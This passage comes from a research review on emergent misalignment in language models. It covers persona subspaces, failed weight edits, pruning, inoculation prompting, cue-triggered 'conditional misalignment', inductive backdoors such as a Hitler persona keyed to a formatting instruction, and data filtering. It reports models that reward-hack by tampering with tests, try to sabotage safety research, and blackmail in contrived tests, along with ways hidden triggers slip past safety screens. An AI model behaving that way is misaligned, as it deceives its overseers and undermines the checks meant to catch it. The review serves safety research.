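Other models show a similar effect. Vetter and colleagues steered four open models with persona features from sparse autoencoders, and about a fifth of the candidate features caused emergent misalignment. In Google's Gemma 3 27B, a feature associated with harmful jailbreaks produced a misalignment rate of 62 per cent, compared with at most 35 per cent from fine-tuning. In Gemma 2 9B, the three strongest features each caused a different form of misalignment, which is evidence against the idea of a single evil persona.

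### Why changing the weights did not work

Nadaf next tried to keep training from writing to the subspace by filtering out, at every step, the part of the gradient that would have made the adapters write directly along the persona lines. The model became about as misaligned with the filter as without it (26.6 and 26.7 per cent), and it learned the bad advice about equally well.

This is probably because the weights can move activations into the subspace indirectly, through later layers, much as the rank-1 adapter did in Soligo, Turner and colleagues' experiments. Suppose an activation has a persona part $p$ and another part $q$, and a later block adds $0.5q$ to $p$. The filter prevents the adapter from raising $p$ directly, but the adapter can raise $q$ by 2, and the later block will then raise $p$ by 1. Removing $p$ from the activations prevents this too, because it sets $p$ to zero however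 the value arose. It also blocks the gradient through $p$, so there is no training pressure to raise $p$.

Nadaf also reports three failed attempts to remove the disposition by editing weights. Only one of them edited a misaligned model. It subtracted from a published fine-tune the part of the weight change that wrote along the persona lines. This part was only 0.3 per cent of the total change, and removing it did not selectively reduce misalignment. Where the edit had any effect, it tended to harm performance on the narrow task more than it reduced misalignment.

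The other two edits changed the original model. In one, Nadaf tried to separate a standing tendency towards misalignment from the ability to portray a bad character on request. Removing the supposed tendency weakened this ability more than it reduced misalignment, although the difference was within the noise.

In the remaining edit, Nadaf stopped six matrices from writing along the persona lines, then steered the edited model along the persona direction. Misalignment began to rise at the same dose as in the unedited model. This would be expected even if the edit had worked as intended, because steering adds the activation that the edited weights no longer write, and later layers can still respond to it. Nadaf also extracted the persona lines again from the edited model and found about 97 per cent of them inside the subspace that the edit was meant to clear. Matrices in the other 45 layers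 could still write to that subspace.

All three tests measured the probabilities of prewritten answers rather than using judged answers, so they are weaker evidence than the activation experiments. They show that these particular edits were ineffective, but they do not rule out removing the disposition with other weight edits.

### When steering away from the persona backfires

Drake and Eberstadt also steered Qwen2.5 models away from their persona direction, rather than removing it, while fine-tuning all the weights on bad medical advice. This made the models more misaligned. In the 7-billion-weight model, the misalignment rate rose from 24 to 51 per cent in the first training run and from 24.2 to 49.7 per cent on average over three runs. In the 32-billion-weight model, it rose from 19.2 to 28.4 per cent. Steering along random directions left the rate at or below its normal level.

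They suggest that training compensates for the steering. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fitting the bad advice requires an activation of 3 along the persona direction and that steering subtracts 2. Training then has to raise the activation to 5, and it stays at 5 once the steering stops. Projection does not encourage this compensation, because it keeps the activation at zero however much training would otherwise raise it.

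Drake and Eberstadt also tried projection during training, on adapters that learned insecure code in the 32-billion-weight model. Misalignment fell from 4.75 to 1.6 per cent, compared with 4.4 per cent for a random direction. With either projection, the model wrote insecure code 8 to 10 per cent of the time, compared with about 28 per cent after ordinary training, so both projections may have weakened the narrow skill. But the skill did not disappear, whereas bad financial advice did in Nadaf's experiment. This supports the idea that the bad advice disappeared because it was part of the persona, since writing insecure code depends less on playing a reckless adviser.

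The two studies explain the reversal differently. Drake and Eberstadt think that opposing the persona direction works when the harm in the training data is hidden, as in insecure code, and can backfire when the harm is overt, as in bad medical advice. But they also count risky financial advice as overt harm, and Nadaf's projection eliminated the misalignment caused by training on that advice.

Nadaf instead attributes the reversal to the difference between subtraction and projection, and this explanation seems more likely. Nadaf supports it with another of Drake and Eberstadt's results, in which projection lowered the misalignment of a model trained on bad medical advice from 21.4 to 9.8 per cent. However, they applied that projection after training, so the result isn't a fair comparison with steering during training. The studies also differ in whether they trained adapters or all the weights.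 Testing projection during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice would show which explanation is right.

### Why pruning succeeded

Nadaf's attempts with weights failed, which is puzzling because Orgad and colleagues reduced broad misalignment in the same 14-billion-weight model by zeroing weights before fine-tuning it on the same kinds of bad advice. Their pruned models still learned the advice.

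Timing may be part of the explanation. If the weights are missing from the start, training has to find a solution without them, whereas a finished model may already have several ways to produce the same behaviour. The experiments on activations fit this, since removing the persona subspace during training prevented all the misalignment, while removing it afterwards eliminated only about a third. But timing can't explain why the gradient filter failed, because the filter ran throughout training. The two edits to the original model also don't show that editing before fine-tuning fails, because Nadaf never fine-tuned the edited models.

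The choice of basis probably matters more. Nadaf found the persona lines in the activations and assumed that the important weights write directly along them, but misaligned models hardly change their weights in that way. Nadaf therefore tried a basis taken from the weights, made up of the eight output directions that three misaligned models had used most, and blocked these directions during a new fine-tuning run. Without the block, about 17 per cent of the weight change in the relevant matrices lay along them, roughly a hundred times the share expected by chance. The block lowered the rate of misaligned answers only from 22.6 to 20.9 per cent and severely weakened the model's ability to portray a bad character on request. Matching the basis to how misaligned models change their weights was therefore not enough to prevent misalignment.

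Pruning cuts individual connections rather than whole directions. Orgad and colleagues chose which connections to cut using an importance score that depends on the gradient of the loss. That gradient passes back through all the later layers, so it includes the indirect effects that Nadaf's edits did not account for. Pruning can also cut connections in matrices that read from the activations, not only in those that write to them.

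The choice of weights therefore seems the best explanation for the difference, although nobody has tested this directly. The choice also gave the pruning study an advantage, because its weights were chosen using answers from an already misaligned model, while Nadaf's persona subspace came from the original model alone.

Nadaf describes, but did not carry out, a calculation that could combine the two methods. It would measure how much each weight in the original model affects the activation along the persona lines, including its effects through later layers. Researchers could then prune the weights with the largest effects, fine-tune the model on bad advice, and check whether broad misalignment falls. They could also compare these weights with the bad-advice weights. A large overlap would suggest that pruning works by removing weights the model uses to activate the persona, while a small overlap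 would leave it unclear how pruning and the persona are connected.

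## Misalignment from ordinary training, and attempts to prevent it (2025 to 2026)

Most of the misaligned models described so far learned from datasets that researchers had filled with bad answers. No developer would knowingly train a commercial model on 6,000 pieces of bad medical advice, so those experiments leave open whether ordinary training can also cause broad misalignment. A more realistic source is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. For example, a model asked to write a program that passes certain tests might tamper with the tests. Reinforcement learning strengthens this behaviour whenever the grader fails to detect it.

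### Cheating as the narrow lesson

Taylor and colleagues (2025) showed that fine-tuning on low-stakes cheating could cause emergent misalignment, so the training data doesn't have to contain dangerous advice. Their dataset, School of Reward Hacks, consists of short tasks such as writing a poem or a function (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, *Homeopathic Learning*, 2026). In each example, the assistant games the stated criterion for a good answer.

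Taylor and colleagues still wrote the cheating into the data, whereas MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, let a model learn to cheat for itself. They first trained it on documents describing reward hacks, then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training. The model reliably learned to exploit the graders. According to Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, it began to misbehave in other ways at about the same point in training, including trying to sabotage safety research. Owain Evans, who worked on the original insecure-code study, says in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning* that the sabotage also occurred when the researchers used the model on a real codebase.

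This is the best evidence that broad misalignment can arise without a dataset of bad answers. The documents make the experiment somewhat artificial, though web pretraining data may well contain similar descriptions. The effect also seems to depend on the model. When other researchers repeated the experiment with open models, including Olmo 3, the models consistently cheated but only sometimes became broadly misaligned.

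MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave their model ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts. Misalignment disappeared from chat-like tests, but up to 70 per cent of it remained on some agentic tests, in which the model carries out tasks with tools. Chat-like tests alone would have missed this remaining misalignment.

### Harmless facts that add up to a person

Training data can change a model broadly even if every example is harmless. Betley and colleagues reported the experiment with archaic bird names in *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* (December 2025). In the same paper, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. Many people like Wagner, and none of the answers was offensive.

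All 90 questions included an instruction to answer in a distinctive format, which the 3,000 ordinary examples in the same dataset did not use. The fine-tuned model normally called itself ChatGPT and behaved well. When a question included the formatting instruction, the model often answered as Hitler and became broadly misaligned. In later tests of such models, 31 per cent of answers to a question about the model's name mentioned Hitler, and 11 per cent of answers to the eight original questions were misaligned.

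These results support the persona account, because the 90 answers have little in common besides their format and the person they describe. They also show a limit of screening data one example at a time, since a reviewer would have no reason to remove any single answer.

### Inoculation prompting

If misalignment spreads because a bad answer is evidence about the speaker, a developer can try to remove that evidence. In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction asking for the bad behaviour to the training examples, and leaves it out when people use the model. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan et al., 2025) and Wichers et al. (2025) introduced the technique.

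The invented example of the good and malicious advisers shows why it might work. In that example, each bad medical answer in the data multiplied the odds of a malicious adviser by 50. If the prompt instead asks for a wrong answer, and both advisers comply half the time, each bad answer is equally likely to come from either adviser, so the odds stay the same however many examples the model sees.

The optimisation account predicts a similar benefit. The instruction already makes the bad answer likely, so the loss starts lower and training changes the weights less. The success of inoculation therefore doesn't favour one account over the other.

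Wichers and colleagues trained a model on demonstrations of cheating on tests, using prompts that asked for the cheating. Anthropic reports that the model did not learn to cheat. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". When tested without that instruction, the models very rarely gave misaligned answers. In MacDiarmid and colleagues' production setting, inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent, and Anthropic has started using it to train Claude.

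Inoculation can have side effects. When Tan and colleagues inoculated a model against answering in Spanish, they also changed how strongly it learned to write in capital letters, and they could not explain why. They also warned that an inoculated model might learn to show the unwanted trait only when a particular cue is present.

### Misalignment that returns with a cue

Dubiński and colleagues investigated that possibility in *Conditional misalignment* (April 2026). They tested inoculation and two simpler remedies: mixing benign data into the bad data, and fine-tuning on benign data afterwards. They asked each model the original questions, first in their usual form and then with an added cue that resembled the training data.

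| Training | Usual questions | With a cue | Cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: recipes, 20% of them poisonous fish dishes | 0% | 8.7% | A fishing trip (one question) |
| GPT-4o: 20% insecure code, 80% helpful chat | under 0.4% | 22.3% | Answer as a Python string |
| GPT-4.1: the same mixture | under 2.1% | 31.2% | Answer as a Python string |
| GPT-4o: insecure code, then 10,000 helpful chats | near 0% | 0.41% | Answer as a Python string |
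| GPT-4.1: insecure code requested for teaching | near 0% | 7.1% | Teaching materials |

Diluting the insecure code with other data mostly hid the misalignment. When the share of insecure code rose from 20 to 90 per cent, GPT-4o's misalignment rate with the cue rose only from 22.3 to 25.0 per cent, so removing most of the insecure code would have done little to lower it. Fine-tuning on benign data afterwards worked far better. Dubiński and colleagues stress that the cue still made misaligned answers about ten times as common, but the rate with the cue was only 0.41 per cent.

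The teaching control showed no misalignment in the original research, but the last row shows that GPT-4.1 became misaligned when the educational wording was restored. The effect was almost absent in GPT-4o, at 0.3 per cent. Betley and colleagues had attributed the original result to the intention behind the code, and a reviewer had attributed it to the benign wording of the requests. Neither explanation predicts the misalignment in GPT-4.1.

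Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on bad data lowers the loss in two ways, by making the model behave worse in general and by making it behave worse in contexts like the training data. The remedies mainly undo the general change. Their account fits Li and colleagues' finding that fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to prompts that resembled the training prompts, and the original GPT-4o result, in which a coding context raised the misalignment rate from 20 to 65 per cent. When a prompt contains a cue to the training context, the misbehaviour is as broad as before, so a cue about code can lead to a misaligned answer about gender roles.

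Inoculation had the same weakness, and the cues that triggered misalignment were harder to predict. After training on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers when evaluators told it to be "maximally truth-seeking". The truth-seeking instruction did not have this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues inoculated models against the Hitler persona with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". This worked in nine of ten training runs. But when they restored the instruction, the models called themselves Hitler almost every time, compared with 31 per cent of the time without inoculation. Telling the models never to adopt unexpected characters could also bring the persona back. The effect on misaligned answers was much smaller. Inoculation lowered their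 rate from 11 to 6 per cent, and restoring the instruction raised it to 13 per cent. With a different inoculation prompt, only very similar prompts brought back the persona.

In Anthropic's production training, unlike in most of these experiments, the model learns from its own answers and reasons in writing before giving them. Both differences seem to help. GPT-4.1 learned to give wrong answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt. When the prompt was restored, the model gave misaligned answers 11.6 per cent of the time if it had written the training answers itself, compared with 21.6 per cent if another model had written them. In DeepSeek-V3.1, including the written reasoning in the training data lowered the rate from 6.3 to 3.1 per cent. However, MacDiarmid and colleagues tested their models without the inoculation prompt, so the reduction of 75 to 90 per cent doesn't show how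 the models behave when a similar prompt appears.

### When clean data strengthens the cue

In November 2026, Clarke and colleagues found that adding clean data to bad data can create a cue that the bad data alone would not. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 970 examples from School of Reward Hacks. The bad examples showed cheating under an inoculation prompt that told the model its only goal was to pass the grading script. The clean examples were the model's own honest answers to other tasks from the same dataset, under an ordinary assistant prompt.

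| Share of bad examples | Misaligned under the inoculation prompt | Misaligned under the assistant prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 4.3% | – |
| 100% | 6.7% | – |
| 27% | 15.7% | 3.7% |
| 20% | 15.7% | 4.5% |

The mixture with 20 per cent bad examples contained only 194 of them, yet it produced more than twice the rate that 970 bad examples had produced. A safety test of the bad examples by themselves would have found almost nothing. A similar prompt the model had not seen in training also raised the rate, to about 10 per cent.

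The effect was strongest when the clean data closely resembled the bad data. When Clarke and colleagues used general instructions from Alpaca, the rate was 9.7 per cent, still above the 6.7 per cent without clean data. With mathematics problems, the rate was 6.0 per cent, so the effect disappeared. They reported each run at its highest rate during training, which makes all the fine-tuned models look somewhat worse than measuring them at a fixed point would.

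The effect is larger in their experiments on harmless traits. They told a copy of Qwen3-8B to reply only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. Fine-tuning the original model on these lists did not make it reply in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, the fine-tuned model replied in German to 72.0 per cent of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the other prompts. Training for just as many steps on the 5,000 lists alone had no effect.

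Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the bad data, the task and the trigger (here the name Michael) always occur together, so either could be responsible for the trait. Let $t$ be how much of the trait the model attributes to the task and $g$ how much it attributes to the trigger. With $n_p$ bad examples and $n_c$ clean ones, training in effect minimises

$$n_p(1-t-g)^2+(a+q\,n_c)\,t^2+c\,g^2$$

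The first term is the error on the bad examples, where $t$ and $g$ should add up to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ are penalties for moving away from the original model. The penalty on the task is much smaller, because the task makes up most of the prompt and is easier to learn from. Clean examples contain the task without the trait, so they add to the penalty on $t$. The number $q$ is 1 if their task matches the bad examples exactly and 0 if it is unrelated. The solution is

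$$g=\frac{1}{1+c/n_p+c/(a+q\,n_c)}$$

Ordinary questions contain the trigger but not the task, so $g$ is the part of the trait that shows up in them. With the illustrative values $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$, 5,000 bad examples alone give a $g$ of about 0.03, because the model attributes nearly all of the trait to the task. Adding 100,000 matching clean examples raises $g$ to 0.76, because they are evidence that the trait comes from the trigger rather than the task.

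The formula also explains why clean data has less effect the less it resembles the bad data, and why the effect peaks when the data is mixed. It explains ordinary emergent misalignment less well. It predicts that without clean data, $g$ stays close to zero however many bad examples there are, but training on bad medical advice alone makes models broadly misaligned. The formula assumes that unrelated questions have nothing in common with the training task, whereas the experiments on shared directions suggest that a model connects them. Clarke and colleagues present the formula only as a simplified hypothesis, and they tested language models with no more than 8 billion weights.

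### Limits of filtering

Developers can also try to remove bad examples before training. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, which Engels and Nanda published in June 2026, investigates why this often works badly. They studied three faults of Google's Gemini models: a tendency to doubt that the year was 2026, a willingness to blackmail someone in a contrived test, and expressions of negative emotion when a user repeatedly told the model it was wrong.

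The team fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's training data and varied which model had written the answers. This hardly affected the level of negative emotion, but it did affect date confusion and blackmail. The model trained on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro had both of these faults, while the one trained on Olmo's original answers, which came from other companies' models, did not. Because the prompts were the same, the faults must have come from the answers.

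They then looked for the answers responsible for each fault. For the confusion about dates, these were the answers to 734 prompts where either set of answers mentioned a date. For blackmail, they were the answers to 540 prompts that led to role-play. Replacing Gemini's answers to these prompts with Olmo's removed the fault, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect.

Replacing a faulty answer shows the model better behaviour. If the answer is only deleted, the model has to work out what to do from the remaining answers, which Gemini also wrote. Google DeepMind could not tell whether the faults survive because those answers contain milder versions of them or because the answers still suggest a speaker who would have them. Date confusion and blackmail are habits passed from one model to another here, rather than misalignment caused by bad advice, but the same difficulty should arise wherever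 many examples point to the same kind of speaker.

Filtering training data sometimes reduces misalignment. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) cites Xiao and Aranguri (2026) as finding this on production datasets, and shows that estimates of each example's influence can identify the examples that contribute most to misalignment. In *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), which tries to predict misalignment from the data before training, editing real training data often improved a model's answers to multiple-choice questions, but it was unclear whether the model's behaviour improved. Anthropic's *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that data that had passed a safety screen could still make a small research model misaligned.

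### Training beneficial traits

A developer can also reward good behaviour and hope that it spreads, rather than keeping bad behaviour out of the data. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in June 2026. They wrote realistic conversations to test 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in 12 subjects such as health, law and engineering. They trained one model with these conversations in place of 5 per cent of its usual reinforcement learning data, and compared it with a model that had the same amount of training on the usual data alone.

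The new model scored higher on 44 of 53 separate tests of alignment and benefit, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. It improved by a statistically significant amount on 30 tests and declined by a statistically significant amount on three. The gains disappeared when the team rewarded general helpfulness on the same conversations, so they came from the reward, not the subject matter of the conversations.

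In the closest counterpart to emergent misalignment, the added conversations were all about health, but the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. Its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400, and its score on a set of questions about alignment rose from 0.940 to 0.983. Its gain on a test based on Betley and colleagues' research was smaller, from 0.840 to 0.877, and could be due to chance.

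Some of the improvement in the model trained on all subjects came from refusing more often. It refused 23.9 per cent of requests in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2 per cent for the baseline, and its refusal rate in everyday chat rose from 1.5 to 2.7 per cent. But on requests that both models answered, it still did better than the baseline in 19 of 20 tests.

The team also fine-tuned this model, and a version from before any reinforcement learning, on bad medical advice. The table shows how far each model's scores fell.

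| Test | Before reinforcement learning | After training on beneficial traits |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's rules for its models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models became much worse at giving medical advice, but the damage spread far less in the trained model. Pruning the bad-advice weights before fine-tuning had a similar effect, whereas removing the persona subspace during training also stopped the model from learning the bad advice. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge a serious weakness in comparing the two models. Only the trained model had reinforcement learning, so the protection may come from reinforcement learning in general and have little to do with beneficial traits. Fine-tuning the baseline from their main experiment in the same way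 would settle this.

### Whether good behaviour spreads by the same route

Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary of the interview with Evans describes "emergent alignment" as a possible mirror image of emergent misalignment. Jagadeesh and colleagues likewise suggest that reinforcement learning may entrench a beneficial persona. Earlier OpenAI research offers some support, since restoring the helpful-assistant features re-aligned misaligned models. The two effects could be opposite changes along a single dimension if training on bad advice weakens the same features that good training strengthens.

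A simpler explanation is that the health conversations taught general habits. Rewarding a model for admitting uncertainty about a drug trial trains it to be honest, which also helps it avoid cheating on code. In emergent misalignment, the resulting behaviour can be much further from the training data, as when a model trained on bad medical advice suggests robbing a bank. A fairer comparison with emergent misalignment would reward only medical accuracy and check whether the model became less willing to seek power or help with crimes.

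In Domingues and colleagues' benchmark, fine-tuning on good answers made models less deceptive on average but hardly changed the other seven behaviours. The models may have had little room to improve, since most had already had extensive training to behave well. Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers may also teach less than rewarding specific traits.

Jagadeesh and colleagues compared behaviour, not activations or weights, so their results can't show whether good and bad behaviour spread through the same mechanism. Researchers could measure whether training on beneficial traits makes the helpful-assistant features more active and the toxic persona less active. They could also prune the bad-advice weights before this training and see whether good behaviour still spreads from health to other subjects. If it spread just as well, good and bad behaviour would depend on at least partly different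 weights.
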